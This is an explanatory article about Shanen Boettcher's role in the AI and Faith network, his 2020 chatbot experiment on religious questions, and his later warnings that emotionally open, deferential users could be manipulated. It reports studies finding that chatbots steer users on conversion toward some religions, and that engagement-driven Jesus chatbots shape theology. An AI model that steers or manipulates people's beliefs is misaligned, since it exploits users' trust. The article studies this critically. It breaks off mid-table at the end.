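# Shanen Boettcher's role in the AI and Faith network and writing for it

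## The AI and Faith network and Boettcher's position in it

Shanen Boettcher is a former Microsoft general manager who earned a doctorate on artificial intelligence and spirituality at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. He belongs to AI and Faith, an interfaith network of technologists, theologians, ethicists and clergy. David Brenner, a Seattle lawyer, started it in 2017 to bring religious perspectives into the debate about AI ethics. The public record of Boettcher's part in the network consists only of one signed article, a few interviews and some membership titles.

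Boettcher worked in technology for 25 years, mainly in product management at Microsoft, according to AI and Faith's profile, *Shanen Boettcher*. He began at Accenture as a consultant and coder, and was a product manager at Netscape and ePeople before joining Microsoft, according to a third-party career directory, The Org's *Shanen Boettcher*. The directory dates his master's degree in religions and education at the University of Warwick to 2016–2019 and his doctorate to 2019–2023. It also lists a later job as chief AI policy officer at AI21 Labs, which builds language models.

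Boettcher's turn to religion began while he was raising his three sons. He and his wife both had demanding software careers, and he stepped back to care for the boys, as he explained in an interview (Beatrice Institute, *Transcript for Episode 78*). Both parents had grown up Catholic. They were not raising their sons in the church but wanted them to know about the world's religions, and Boettcher decided that he had to learn the subject first. That decision led him to Warwick, and his search for a master's course also led him to Eric Stoddart, the St Andrews scholar with whom he later developed his dissertation. The network's profile credits Boettcher with "an interfaith perspective", which fits this history, but it does not mention a faith of his own.

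### How the network began and what it is for

Brenner came to AI from risk management. He litigated insurance claims for policyholders for three decades, in later years mostly for technology companies. Linda Kinstler reported in *Can Silicon Valley Find God?*, a July 2021 New York Times essay, that Brenner came across James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* in the library of his Seattle church. Barrat argues that humans will face a mortal struggle with artificial intelligence and may go extinct. In a 2023 interview (Beatrice Institute, *transcript for episode 84*), Brenner recalled that he first thought this was silly, but decided to pay more attention when he saw Bill Gates and Elon Musk among the blurbs on the back cover. He then read Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which describes a future in which godlike beings replace humans and a "data religion" supersedes humanism. Kinstler reported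 that this vision seemed both false and blasphemous to Brenner.

Brenner set out to form a "bridge building" organisation, a phrase that predates the interest in AI. In *Faith at Work Over the Life Course*, Brenner (2020) described looking for "bridgebuilders" across the political and cultural rancour that was splitting the evangelical world. By the time of Kinstler's essay, the aim was to connect the technology industry with the religions, so that tech workers would not think they had to invent morality afresh and would have help resisting the pull of unlimited profit. Brenner has repeatedly made the underlying argument that religions have worked for thousands of years on the questions AI raises (what makes humans different from machines, whether human choice is real, what counts as truth), and that the people who build AI mostly discuss these questions without the religions.

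The network's interfaith form came from Brenner's work in global health. Some years earlier, he had helped launch a faith committee for the Washington Global Health Alliance, an umbrella group in Seattle, with a Muslim doctor and a Jewish prosthetics expert as co-chairs. The committee developed good practices for sending volunteer doctors and nurses on short missions. In 2023, Brenner said he had learned from it that secular participants listen better when the major religions work together and press the points on which they agree.

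Kinstler attributed AI and Faith's refusal to adopt a creed to a calculation that a group without one would have a better chance of real influence. In its 2018 launch statement, the group said that it presupposed some common values but no common theology, would not speak with a single voice, and welcomed ethicists and technologists with no religion who thought believers should have a place in the discussion. Brenner has since added that members can speak from inside a tradition without watering it down. The group's breadth had practical effects early on. When Brenner approached two large mosques in the Seattle area, he found them well ahead of him. Yasmin Ali, a computer scientist at one of them, told Kinstler this was because Muslims and people of colour were already living with profiling.

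Kinstler found that members had no prescriptions for how to build AI and no "rigid policy goals"; they wanted to take part in the conversation. She did identify some aims, which she called classically liberal, in their opposition to wider surveillance, faster-growing inequality and mass disenfranchisement. She also thought the project was partly self-preservation, a way for the religions to stay culturally relevant. Her essay is an opinion piece by a sympathetic observer who had taken part in Boettcher's research, and it describes the network as it was in 2021. In 2023 Brenner still maintained that AI and Faith was an educational nonprofit that did not lobby. But by the end of 2025, in his annual report, AI and Faith's *Getting Up to Speed on AI&F's Strong 2025* (2025), he was describing a much more definite goal than joining the conversation, a project to write measurable, certifiable standards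 for AI products that religious communities use.

All these aims come from Brenner, the organisation, or Kinstler's reading of them. Boettcher himself is not known to have said what the network is for. In his interviews, he discusses his own research and what he thinks religious leaders should do about AI.

### How the network works

AI and Faith started as a loose group of people from Seattle congregations, universities and companies. It filed incorporation papers in Washington State on October 17, 2018, with a board of four, and received its federal tax exemption that December. Accounts of its beginning differ slightly. Kinstler dates the founding to 2017, while the launch statement refers to organisational meetings from the start of 2018. Brenner usually appears as sole founder, but Greg Cootsona names Thomas Osborn as co-founder in *Looking Forward to 2026*.

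In its first years the network depended on Brenner's time. At a retreat in January 2020, the directors narrowed the mission to providing "faith-informed resources" for religious people who work, or are training to work, in AI. They also chose a think tank as their model, AI and Faith (2020) reported. In August the board appointed two of its members, Gretchen Huizinga and Daniel Rasmus, to the new, unpaid posts of executive director and director of research, according to AI and Faith's *Founding Experts Gretchen Huizinga and Dan Rasmus Named as Executive Director*. This seems not to have relieved Brenner much, since two years later he wrote in AI and Faith's *AI&F's Evolving Leadership* that he had been both chair and de facto executive director from the start.

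That 2022 article also describes a reorganisation relevant to Boettcher's title. The network had previously called its members Founding Experts, but now divided them into Research Fellows, Contributing Fellows (with a lighter grade of Contributing Member) and Advisors. AI and Faith's *About Us* lists the current duties. Research Fellows define issues, track research on religious perspectives on AI and connect the people doing it. Contributing Fellows staff the working teams, which edit the newsletter, plan events, recruit members and partners, and run the website and other media. Advisors lend expertise to the board and the fellows, speak at events and maintain ties with partner organisations. In 2022 a Contributing Fellow could expect to work six to eight hours a month. The Research Fellows are a small part of the network, with 18 people in 2025. They present their work to one another at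 monthly meetings and draft grant proposals.

The membership has nearly tripled since Kinstler counted "almost 80" in 2021. Brenner put it at over 100 in 2022 and 130 in 2023, and AI and Faith's directory, *Our Experts*, had 223 entries by August 2026. The charity's revenue was about $14,000 in 2022, according to tax data that Intellispect republishes, and about $83,000 in 2024, according to Siviq, a similar service. It paid no salaries in either year. In April 2025 the Murdock Trust, a foundation, awarded it $360,000 over three years for staff.

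The grant paid for Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister and lecturer in comparative religion, who became executive director on October 1, 2025. AI and Faith introduced him as its first executive director, although Huizinga had earlier been appointed to the post without pay. Brenner remains board chair. Mark Graves, who works on computer science and theology, is the part-time research director, and a programme coordinator, Penny Yuen, supports the volunteer teams. For 2026 Cootsona planned teaching material for congregations, more publishing, a possible conference, and separate member groups for Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. In Princeton Theological Seminary's *Greg Cootsona, MDiv '91, Brings Faith into the AI Conversation*, he said his wider goals include protecting privacy and making sure that AI does not marginalize the voices of underrepresented groups.

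AI and Faith's largest current project is Religious Voices and Responsible AI, run jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology and security policy. They launched it on October 30, 2025 with money from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the risks of powerful technologies; Brenner put the shared grant at almost $500,000. They plan courses for clergy, discussion guides and short videos for congregations, and an online hub that points people to public consultations on AI. Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) lists the pilot communities as non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The project's stated concerns include AI's influence on belief, including persuasion and manipulation,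 which is close to Boettcher's own subject. However, Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) does not include him among the fifteen people it lists, though its introduction gives the total as thirteen.

### Boettcher's titles and the board question

The byline of Boettcher's 2020 article for the network gives his title as "Founding Expert". Kinstler called him a "founding member" in July 2021. In August 2026, the directory listed him as a Research Fellow whose fields were ethics and product development.

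"Founding member" and "Founding Expert" are almost certainly the same title. In the launch statement now on the network's website, Amazon is a "Founding Expert" of the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, apparently because someone replaced "founding member" with "Founding Expert" throughout the site. Neither version proves that Boettcher was there at the beginning. Huizinga was also a Founding Expert, and by her own account she got in touch after her husband read about the organisation in the Seattle Times. The title evidently went to early recruits as well as to people at the first meetings, so it places Boettcher in the network by 2020 but doesn't establish the year he joined.

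It is also unclear when he became a Research Fellow. The rank dates from the reorganisation that Brenner described in 2022. In the interview about his finished doctorate, Boettcher called the religion scholar Robert Geraci "one of our research fellows", and the directory lists Geraci at that rank. The word "our" suggests that Boettcher was speaking as a member of the network, and perhaps as a fellow himself, but he made the remark in passing to an interviewer from the same network.

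These titles don't show whether he sat on the board, so the evidence has to come from lists of directors. All six directors at the January 2020 retreat were Founding Experts, but so were many people who were not directors. A Research Fellow can also be a director. Graves is both, and Huizinga described herself as both in 2023.

One such list is in AI and Faith's notice of Huizinga's appointment, *Microsoft Research Podcast Producer and Host Gretchen Huizinga*. The notice is undated, but two others indicate that she joined the board between January and August 2020. The January 2020 retreat had six directors, and the appointment notice adds Huizinga to six others. She was already on the board at the August 5 meeting where she became executive director. The notice of that meeting gives no year either, but it refers to the change to a think tank, which the board had decided on in January 2020.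 The lists for other years come from the network's announcements and tax returns.

| Date | Directors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Brenner, Rasmus, Bruce Baker, Salah Dandan | AI and Faith |
| January–August 2020 | Brenner, Rasmus, Baker, Dandan, Huizinga, Marsh Kellegrew, Reid Maclellan | AI and Faith |
| 2022 | Brenner, Huizinga, Osborn, Atsuko Tamura, Lewis McMurran | Intellispect |
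| 2024 | Brenner, Huizinga, Osborn, McMurran, Graves | Siviq |
| 2025 | Brenner, Osborn, McMurran, Graves, Harris Bor, Brenda Ng, Daniel Weiner | AI and Faith |

Boettcher is on none of the lists, and no other source supports a board seat. A short unlisted term is possible because the lists have gaps at 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the tax returns may omit people who left partway through a year. For example, Kellegrew handed over as treasurer to Tamura during 2022, and only Tamura is in that year's data.

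There is no sign that Boettcher held a lesser office either. Brenner's 2022 article lists the leaders of the working teams, and Boettcher is not among them. In the 2026 directory, members who hold a post tend to mention it. The entries identify Brenner as board chair, Graves as research director, and Thomas Arnold, a robotics researcher, as joint leader of the programmes team. Boettcher's profile mentions the doctorate, the Microsoft years and the Warwick degree, but no post in the network.

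## The 2020 article and the experiment behind it

Boettcher's one known article for AI and Faith, *No Really, Ask Me Anything*, is a short report written midway through his doctoral research. He had spent a summer watching people ask voice assistants and chatbots religious questions, and he came away thinking that machines might help people learn about their own faith and other people's, because people find it less awkward to ask a machine.

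The network's website gives no date for the article. Boettcher wrote that he had done the fieldwork over the summer of 2020 and was still analysing the transcripts, and by mid-2021 he was describing his results to Kinstler. He therefore most likely wrote the article in late 2020, though early 2021 is possible.

AI and Faith's research page lists his 2023 thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Spirituality*, but no other articles or talks by him. His known podcast interviews were for other organisations. In a 75-minute podcast episode from September 2021, he discussed whether an AI should give people answers from their own religion or introduce them to other religions, both of which he had done in his experiment.

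### The aim of the research

Boettcher began the article with an aim broader than its argument. He wanted to develop an ethical framework for evaluating AI products by asking people what it was like to use them, what they took away from the experience, and how it affected their decisions, rather than by studying source code, privacy reports or corporate mission statements. He chose religious information because religion is so personal and influential in people's lives. He also thought religions and algorithms were alike in sorting people into groups. "You're either in the group or you're out of the group," he told Kinstler.

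The article contains neither the framework nor any criteria for telling a good product from a bad one. One of Boettcher's own findings also illustrates a problem with relying on experience alone. In the Beatrice Institute interview, he said that many participants mistrusted smart speakers but did not think of their phones as surveillance devices to the same degree, even though phones also have always-on microphones. Under a framework built only from what people feel, the phone would rate as the safer device, and someone would have to read the privacy report to find out whether it is.

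### How the experiment worked

Boettcher recruited 32 people and met each of them by video call. They were Jews, Christians, Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus and "nones", people with no religious affiliation. He later called the nones atheists, which is a narrower term. Several of them had grown up in religious families and simply had no practice of their own.

He had a list of ten "big questions", his term for questions that most religions try to answer. The list grew out of his master's work on how to teach children about religion. Some questions were about a person's own life, such as how to be happy or why there is suffering. Others were about right and wrong and how to treat people, and the rest were about whether there is a god, how everything came about and what happens after death.

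Participants put these questions to voice assistants on Amazon and Google speakers, a text-message chatbot, a web chatbot and an internet search engine, all of which Boettcher called "AI entities". He divided the questions evenly among the entities, so each participant asked each one only one or two questions, because asking every question on every entity would have taken too long.

Boettcher selected the answers himself from websites that claimed to represent each worldview, and found this easier for some faiths than for others. He then set up the AI entities to deliver them. He told participants clearly that this was a simulation he had made. He knew each person's religion in advance and arranged for 60 to 70 per cent of the answers to agree with it.

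A Christian, for example, would get six or seven Christian answers, a couple from other traditions and perhaps one non-religious answer. This person might ask a smart speaker how to treat others and get a Christian reply, then ask the text-message chatbot what happens after death and get a Buddhist one. Participants rated the answers, using a scale from 1 to 7 in the session Kinstler described. Boettcher then talked with them for an hour or two about their reactions. He included answers from outside each person's religion to see what happens when a machine contradicts someone's beliefs.

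Kinstler took part in June 2020 as an occasionally observant Jew. From her computer, she spoke to an Amazon device in Boettcher's home in Seattle, 800 miles away. When she asked whether humans are special among living things, Alexa first replied that it wasn't sure, because it was having trouble reaching Boettcher's script. After Boettcher coaxed it, Alexa answered that animals, plants and even inanimate objects have souls, but that the "divine essence" of the human soul sets people above and apart. Kinstler gave this a 3, since she doubted that humans should be set above other living things. She then asked a Google speaker how she should treat others. It recommended the Golden Rule, which she gave high marks.

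Her two scores show how hard the ratings are to interpret. She was rating whether she agreed with an answer, not whether the machine had explained it well or taught her anything. The device, the question and the religious content all differed between the two answers, so without her explanation nobody could tell which of them had led her to give Alexa the lower score. Her essay does not identify the tradition behind either answer.

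The experiment was too small to separate these effects. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had five or six people, who together heard around twenty answers from outside their own tradition, spread over several religions and devices. Boettcher reported no average scores in the article and sensibly relied on the conversations instead.

The wording of the scripts may also have encouraged participants to treat the machines as if they were people, which Boettcher later reported they readily did. The Google speaker began its reply with "Good question, Linda" and went on to describe what "we" try to do, while Alexa began with "I believe".

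### Why a machine might be easier to ask

Boettcher based his argument partly on research into topic avoidance, which means avoiding a subject in conversation to protect oneself or a relationship. He quoted a 2004 study by René Dailey and Nicholas Palomares, which found that people avoid fewer topics with those they feel close to. He cited Marcel Harper for the claim that religious people feel uncomfortable discussing religion with non-religious people and often try not to. He also cited Alan Mikkelson and Colin Hesse's finding that conversations about religion are less risky when both people know they hold similar beliefs. Harper's paper seems the weakest support of the three because it is about religious students' stereotypes of nonreligious people.

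If these studies are right, people are least likely to discuss religion with someone of another faith whom they don't know well, even though that person could teach them the most.

Boettcher thought a machine could get around this. His participants felt more comfortable asking a machine about morality or the afterlife than asking a person, and they did not take offence when its answers contradicted their beliefs. He compared this with a 2003 study by Nicole Shechtman and Leonard Horowitz of how people behave differently with computers than with other people. He thought his participants were likewise more cooperative and forgiving than they might have been with a human, and guessed they felt no need to compete with the machine or convince it that it was wrong. He also cited Andrea Guzman, a scholar of human-machine communication, who found that people put such devices in a role between human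 and machine, giving them human characteristics despite knowing they are machines.

The article's original contribution was to combine these two bodies of research. Boettcher told the Beatrice Institute that research on how people respond to machines had mostly dealt with subjects like news, weather and driving directions, while theologians who studied how people form their beliefs had often left out technology.

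Several participants suggested a device that they could switch into "Buddha Mode" or "Jesus Mode" and question about that religion, because they would have been uncomfortable asking a believer the same questions. Many said they liked being able to ask "stupid" questions without fear of judgement. In the later interview, Boettcher said participants felt the machine wouldn't judge them even if someone was tracking what they said.

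People who already trusted a device such as Alexa were more positive about the exchange, while people who distrusted it also distrusted its answers. Dailey and Palomares similarly found that in human relationships, people are more open with a partner they already feel comfortable with. So a machine doesn't remove the barrier for everyone, as some people will be warier of a smart speaker than of a neighbour. Boettcher concluded that the way people first meet a technology strongly affects whether they will accept information from it. Many people now seem ready to do so. According to Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth*, research by Barna Group and Gloo found that one adult in three considers AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's.

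At the end of the article, Boettcher proposed some uses. He thought that text-message chatbots and voice assistants could draw people into conversations about faith, or back into them, and he suggested "missionary, educational, counseling or discipling applications". (Discipling means training believers in the practice of their religion.)

### How strong the evidence is

Boettcher wrote that it was too early for definite conclusions and that machines "may" be able to play this role. A sample of 32 volunteers can show that a reaction exists but not how common it is. The network's profile of Boettcher describes the thesis as being about people in the Pacific Northwest, and people who volunteer for a study of religion and technology are probably more comfortable with both than most people are. Kinstler, for example, had asked to join because she was already reporting on the subject.

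A more serious gap is that Boettcher described no comparison group that put the same questions to a person. The claim that a machine is easier to ask therefore rests on participants' own accounts of how they would have felt asking a human. Boettcher was on the call while they questioned the devices, and they then discussed their beliefs with him for up to two hours, sometimes quite emotionally. They could evidently talk about religion with another person, at least with an interested researcher who had invited them to.

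He had also chosen the core questions, so participants didn't have to think of awkward ones, and "Why is there evil in the world?" is hardly embarrassing to ask. His argument depends most on questions that could offend a believer, but the article mentions those mainly as ones participants would like to ask in future.

The finding about judgement has some independent support. In *Techno-spirituality*, Meservy, Broadbent and colleagues (2025) gave survey respondents from around the world the chance to talk to a prototype spiritual chatbot, then asked how it had affected their faith. Many were enthusiastic about getting instant answers to difficult questions in a "nonjudgemental space", and some preferred the chatbot to faith leaders, family or friends. Some also worried that people would rely on it too much and neglect traditional practices. On the whole, respondents favoured using such chatbots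 to strengthen faith.

These respondents used a working chatbot, so their comfort is unlikely to come from anything peculiar to Boettcher's scripts or to his presence on the call. Otherwise, the two studies have the same weaknesses. Meservy and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, and people willing to try a spiritual chatbot may well like the idea already. The respondents also assessed the effect on their own faith, right after trying the prototype. And the researchers asked only about people's own faith, so they didn't test Boettcher's more interesting suggestion that machines could teach people about someone else's.

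Survey evidence from the United States suggests that embarrassment may not be the main reason believers turn to AI. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 people in two studies and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with modest correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. In the second study, the more religious participants did not score higher on fear of negative judgement, so that fear could not explain the link. The best explanation was that they sought moral advice more often from all kinds of sources. Their greater willingness to see chatbots as moral authorities explained a smaller part of the link.

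This doesn't refute Boettcher, because Zheng and colleagues studied why religious people consult chatbots more than others do, while he claimed that a machine makes religious questions easier for people in general. Their scale also measured a general fear of being judged rather than nervousness about asking a Muslim about Islam. But their results suggest that people may ask a chatbot such questions simply because they ask them everywhere.

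### Learning about a faith and being recruited to it

Many participants said that the AI entities had given them new perspectives, but Boettcher did not report testing what they knew about other religions before and after. He looked instead for signs that information was turning into knowledge, meaning that people made decisions or acted on it. He told the Beatrice Institute about participants who said that they would have a deeper conversation with their family about what they believed, or that they needed to go back to church. Both examples are about the participant's own religion. He did not check whether anyone followed through, and he named a long-term study as one way to extend the research.

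Learning also depends on the answers being right, and the experiment couldn't test whether a machine would describe a religion fairly on its own. A religion scholar told BU Today that chatbots had at first given very simple answers about religion, and racialised, stereotypical ones about religions like Voodoo. Such mistakes are a particular problem for something like "Buddha Mode", because its users wouldn't know enough about Buddhism to notice them.

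General-purpose chatbots may also be poor at starting the conversations about faith that Boettcher hoped for. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), a consortium of researchers from four US universities compared AI answers on subjects such as grief, forgiveness and lying with what 1,125 American adults expected. The adults thought religion belonged in the answers 45 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, but it appeared 5 to 16 per cent of the time. Boettcher's participants heard far more about religion because he had included it in his experiment.

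His list of uses raises a different problem because it includes both education and missionary work. A teacher succeeds if a pupil can describe Buddhism accurately, even if the pupil finds it unconvincing, while a missionary hopes the pupil will become a Buddhist. Boettcher knew teaching about religion well, since Warwick, where he took his master's degree, is known for its work on the British curriculum that teaches all pupils about world religions. Yet he recommended the same technology for both, arguing that it lowers social barriers and makes people feel less judged. Someone who asks for "Jesus Mode" to find out what Christians think has not asked to be converted, and feeling safe could make that person easier to convert as well as to teach. Boettcher does not discuss this risk in the article.

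A chatbot can favour a religion even if nobody designed it to promote one. Axios reported that the same consortium found a repeatable pattern of steering in every model it tested when people asked about conversion. The models leaned towards Catholicism, Sikhism and the Baha'i faith, and away from Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The researchers want models to recognise when religious help is relevant without assuming that the user wants it. Boettcher's participants had some protection that ordinary users lack, because he had told them he built the simulation and spent an hour or more discussing it with them afterwards.

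## What Boettcher later said about machines and religious influence

After analysing his interviews, Boettcher sounded more worried than he had in the 2020 article. He still thought machines could help people explore religion. But his participants had opened up to the devices so easily, and accepted their answers so readily, that he thought they could also be used to manipulate people.

### The later interviews

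He described these conclusions in three interviews, none of which AI and Faith published. The first was a call with Kinstler a few weeks before her July 2021 essay. The second was a September 2021 podcast episode, *Technology, AI, and Spirituality*. Its published notes list topics but not his answers. The topics include whether talking to an AI affects people's religious beliefs, how to prevent religious bias in AI systems, and whether the source of a voice changes how people interpret what they hear.

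Boettcher's fullest account outside the thesis is his Beatrice Institute interview with Gretchen Huizinga, who also served on AI and Faith's board. The transcript is undated, but the interview almost certainly took place between February and August 2023. Boettcher discusses the AI answers in Bing, which Microsoft introduced that February. His interview is episode 78 of the series, and episode 84, with David Brenner, came out on August 23, according to Beatrice Institute's *AI and Faith with David Brenner* (2023).

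AI and Faith later published Boettcher again, in *Faithful AI*, an anthology of short stories set in 2045 with commentary by experts. His essay apparently responds to Chris Braniff's "Repair Man", about a maintenance man who fixes "Jesus kiosks", where people meet a computer-generated Jesus with realistic sights, sounds and smells. AI and Faith commissioned the essays after merging with a group called AI Theology in autumn 2023, so Boettcher wrote his after all three interviews. He also discussed the essay on the network's podcast, in a conversation that covered authority, digital spirituality and the limits of "big tech religion". AI and Faith added a notice that guests' views are their own.

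### Information, knowledge and the four voices

Boettcher's central hypothesis was that AI could play a significant role in distributing religious information and turning it into religious knowledge, by which he meant information that people act on. For example, a smart speaker's advice to forgive one's enemies would become knowledge in this sense if it led a man to phone the brother he hadn't spoken to in years.

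This definition is unusual because it leaves out whether the information is true. Someone who changes their life because of a garbled account of Buddhism would also have gained "knowledge". Boettcher was really looking for influence, and his findings are easier to understand if read that way.

He also defined artificial intelligence by its effect. In his study, an exchange with a machine counted as intelligent if the person found it intelligent. This let him treat a scripted speaker and a search engine as the same kind of thing, but it also meant he was studying people's reactions rather than what the machines could do.

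Boettcher was prepared for participants to reject the idea of asking a machine about God, and would have counted that as a valid result. Huizinga asked whether acting on information was the same as putting one's faith in it. Boettcher agreed that faith and wisdom went deeper and said they were outside the scope of his study, which could detect only the first signs of a change.

To place machines among the other things that shape belief, he used a scheme by Helen Cameron and colleagues, who study how churches form their views and put them into practice. They distinguish four "voices" of theological reflection, which Boettcher explained as follows:

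- The **normative** voice is that of sacred texts and a religion's other official texts.
- The **formal** voice is that of the religious officials who interpret them, such as rabbis, imams or monks.
- The **espoused** voice is how a group describes its own beliefs.
- The **operant** voice is what the group observably does.

If a congregation reads scripture about generosity, hears sermons on it and thinks of itself as generous, but gives very little away, its operant voice contradicts the other three.

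Boettcher raised the idea that AI could be a fifth voice, since people get so much of their information through technology, but he didn't insist on it. He expected Cameron's group to reply that technology is one of many outside forces that already act on the espoused and operant voices, and he claimed only to have observed an opportunity for influence. Genealogies of Modernity's summary of the interview, *Can AI Reignite Our Faith?*, goes further by suggesting that a fifth voice might succeed the four.

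His caution seems right. In one paragraph, a chatbot can quote the Qur'an, paraphrase an imam and repeat what ordinary Muslims write online. These sources already existed, but now a company's software selects among them.

### How participants reacted

Participants tended to assume that the answers reflected somebody's opinions. When Alexa answered, some reasoned that the answer came from Amazon, that Jeff Bezos probably believed it, and that it made sense because people at Amazon were very logical. They had different expectations of Google. They knew that Boettcher had built the simulation, but they attributed his choice of scripts to a company that had nothing to do with it.

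Boettcher compared people's search for meaning in the machine's answers to reading a horoscope. They wanted to know why they had received a particular answer, and if it conflicted with their beliefs, some decided that it addressed a doubt they already had. This may matter more than the remarks about Bezos, because people who find a personal reason for an unwelcome answer are persuading themselves to accept it.

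Boettcher's account of this finding changed a little. In 2021 he told Kinstler he was surprised at how many people had immediately treated the devices as fellow humans. Two years later he said earlier research had led him to expect this, although it went deeper than he had anticipated.

By then he said that people's memories had surprised him most. Some would say that an answer was something their grandmother used to tell them, or that their father always talked about. Others remembered going to church with their parents. If the relative had died, the conversation often became emotional.

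The nones reached this state more readily than the religious participants. The answers reminded those with a religious upbringing of the language of their childhoods. Boettcher heard a kind of longing in this and told Kinstler, "There's something that is wanted here."

That is a lot to conclude from what were probably five or six nones. A person can be moved by the words of a childhood prayer because they miss a parent, without missing the religion. Boettcher also didn't compare the machines with other ways of delivering the same words, such as an old hymn book, which might have had the same effect.

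Boettcher also found deference, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine gave it. His everyday example was two people who settle a disagreement about who holds some record by looking it up. He found that the habit carried over to existential questions. Participants said that an answer must be right because it came from somewhere and somebody had thought it through, and that perhaps they just didn't fully understand it. But people who distrusted a device also distrusted its answers, and Kinstler readily gave Alexa 3 out of 7.

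Deference seems at odds with what participants wanted from a voice. Boettcher found that men and women of every background disliked the male voices, which they considered too authoritative, bossy or dictatorial. There was no sign of the effect suggested by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who thought a male voice might be more powerful for people from Western religions because men have traditionally spoken for those religions.

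Huizinga asked whether this was only habit, since companies had given their assistants female voices and people had got used to them. Boettcher replied with a theory from earlier research that people want such devices to be subordinate helpers, and that gender stereotypes then lead them to expect a woman's voice. That doesn't rule out habit, because by 2020 people had been hearing Siri and Alexa for years, so either explanation could account for the result. Only people who had never used an assistant could help distinguish the two.

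Boettcher was struck that people wanted a machine to be a servant and then believed it as they would a superior. The two may be connected if people are less inclined to argue with a voice that doesn't seem to give orders.

Participants liked the phone best. They associated computers with work and disagreed sharply about smart speakers. Text messaging was the simplest interface in the experiment, but people found it the most intimate and the most useful, perhaps because it is how they hear from friends. Some Muslim participants thought a phone could help them keep up the five daily prayers, even at work. The finding about text messaging is still relevant, since typing to a chatbot on a phone feels much like texting.

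### Why Boettcher saw a danger

Boettcher based the warning on the combination of these reactions. When an answer brings back a memory, the person becomes emotional and more open to influence. They don't feel judged, so they say more than they would to a neighbour, and they are inclined to believe what they hear next. Boettcher told Huizinga that this would be "a place of great power" for anyone who wanted to guide or manipulate people.

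Boettcher told Kinstler that he did not want algorithms to "just run" in this area and choose what to show people based on whether they clicked on the advertisements beside it. Such a system learns what holds attention. If people linger over answers that remind them of a dead father, it will produce more of those answers, whether or not they are accurate or helpful.

Products with these incentives now exist. *The new artificial intelligence gospel*, from North-West University in South Africa, describes a researcher's test of five of the most popular Jesus chatbots. For-profit firms made them, no church created or endorsed any of them, and the researcher concluded that the need for engagement and advertising revenue shaped their theology. This supports Boettcher's fear about motives, though testing the chatbots' answers cannot show whether users' beliefs changed.

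Huizinga was more troubled by privacy. She was most scared that people felt they were speaking in private while a company collected everything they said, perhaps to train another model. She recalled ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and the woman who asked its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Boettcher answered that his participants cared more about not being judged, which explains why they talked so freely but doesn't make it any safer. The data collection also adds to his worry about manipulation, because a manipulator could use a record of what someone has confessed to choose which memories to use.

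Boettcher thought the newer chatbots would make people more deferential. At the time, Bing showed its usual list of links beside a written AI answer. He said people could see that someone had ranked the links and placed advertisements among them. The written answer gave fewer clues to where it came from, felt more authoritative, and left people with less sense of choosing for themselves. He also predicted that people would have deeper and more intimate conversations with a chatbot because, unlike a priest or rabbi, it has unlimited time.

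*The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. These conversations involve the emotional openness that concerned Boettcher, even when they don't touch on religion.

The two surveys by Zheng and colleagues, from March and September 2025, partly test Boettcher's claims about deference and anthropomorphism. They found that religious people were more inclined to see chatbots as moral authorities, which fits what he said about deference. The second survey also measured how much people anthropomorphised chatbots, but Zheng and colleagues do not include this among their main explanations.

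A survey of this kind can't show whether people consult chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. It also provides little evidence about differences between religions, because more than half of the respondents were Christian and each survey included only four Muslims, four Jews and three Buddhists.

There is also evidence against Boettcher's view. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by J. C. Jackson and colleagues in which exposure to robot preachers undermined people's religious commitment. Listening to a robot's sermon is very different from texting a machine a private question, but the result gives reason to doubt that machines are persuasive about religion in every form.

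### Advice to religious leaders

Huizinga said that a potential cult leader would find these results very interesting, and asked how religious institutions could use the same power for good. Boettcher answered that religious organisations had mostly failed when they tried to restrict access to information and technology, and that steering people away from AI would fail too. He advised religious leaders to find out how their faith appears online and then provide experiences of their own.

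He gave no examples of failed restrictions, but Zheng and colleagues' results support him. Religious institutions have been openly wary of AI in matters of faith, and the Vatican has cautioned against putting artefacts in God's place. Yet the study's more religious respondents asked chatbots for moral advice more often than the less religious ones did.

The second half of his advice is harder to follow. Zheng and colleagues recount that an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch because of a public backlash. Of the four voices, the title presented the software as a formal one, and many Catholics evidently would not accept that from a machine. A chatbot that only explained doctrine might have met less resistance.

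Boettcher also didn't explain how a church should avoid manipulating people with its own chatbot. The chatbot's users would be just as emotional and deferential as users of any other, and a church has a stronger interest than Amazon in what they come to believe. He may have been closer to an answer in his other work at the time, helping to write guidelines for technology startups on their business models, their data and the biases in that data.

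### How chatbots treat religion now

Boettcher said in 2023 that ChatGPT often avoided religious and existential questions by replying that it was just a demo. He assumed that the information was in the model and that OpenAI had blocked access to it. His remark describes only early systems. Even then, when Huizinga asked about the Gospel, ChatGPT gave her more or less the answer she would have given herself.

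According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026), OpenAI reports more than 70 million requests about religion each week. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so that is roughly one request a week for every thirteen users.

However, the models seldom bring up religion themselves. The best evidence comes from the four-university Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, which released three studies in May 2026. All four universities (Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva) have a religious affiliation. The researchers evaluated 27 language models using 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage, addiction and meaning. For the test of how often religion appeared, they reported results for 14 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 and Gemini 3.1. They compared these with 11,250 ratings from American adults of whether religion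 belonged in the answers. Axios gave the results by subject:

| Subject | Adults expected religion in the answer | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
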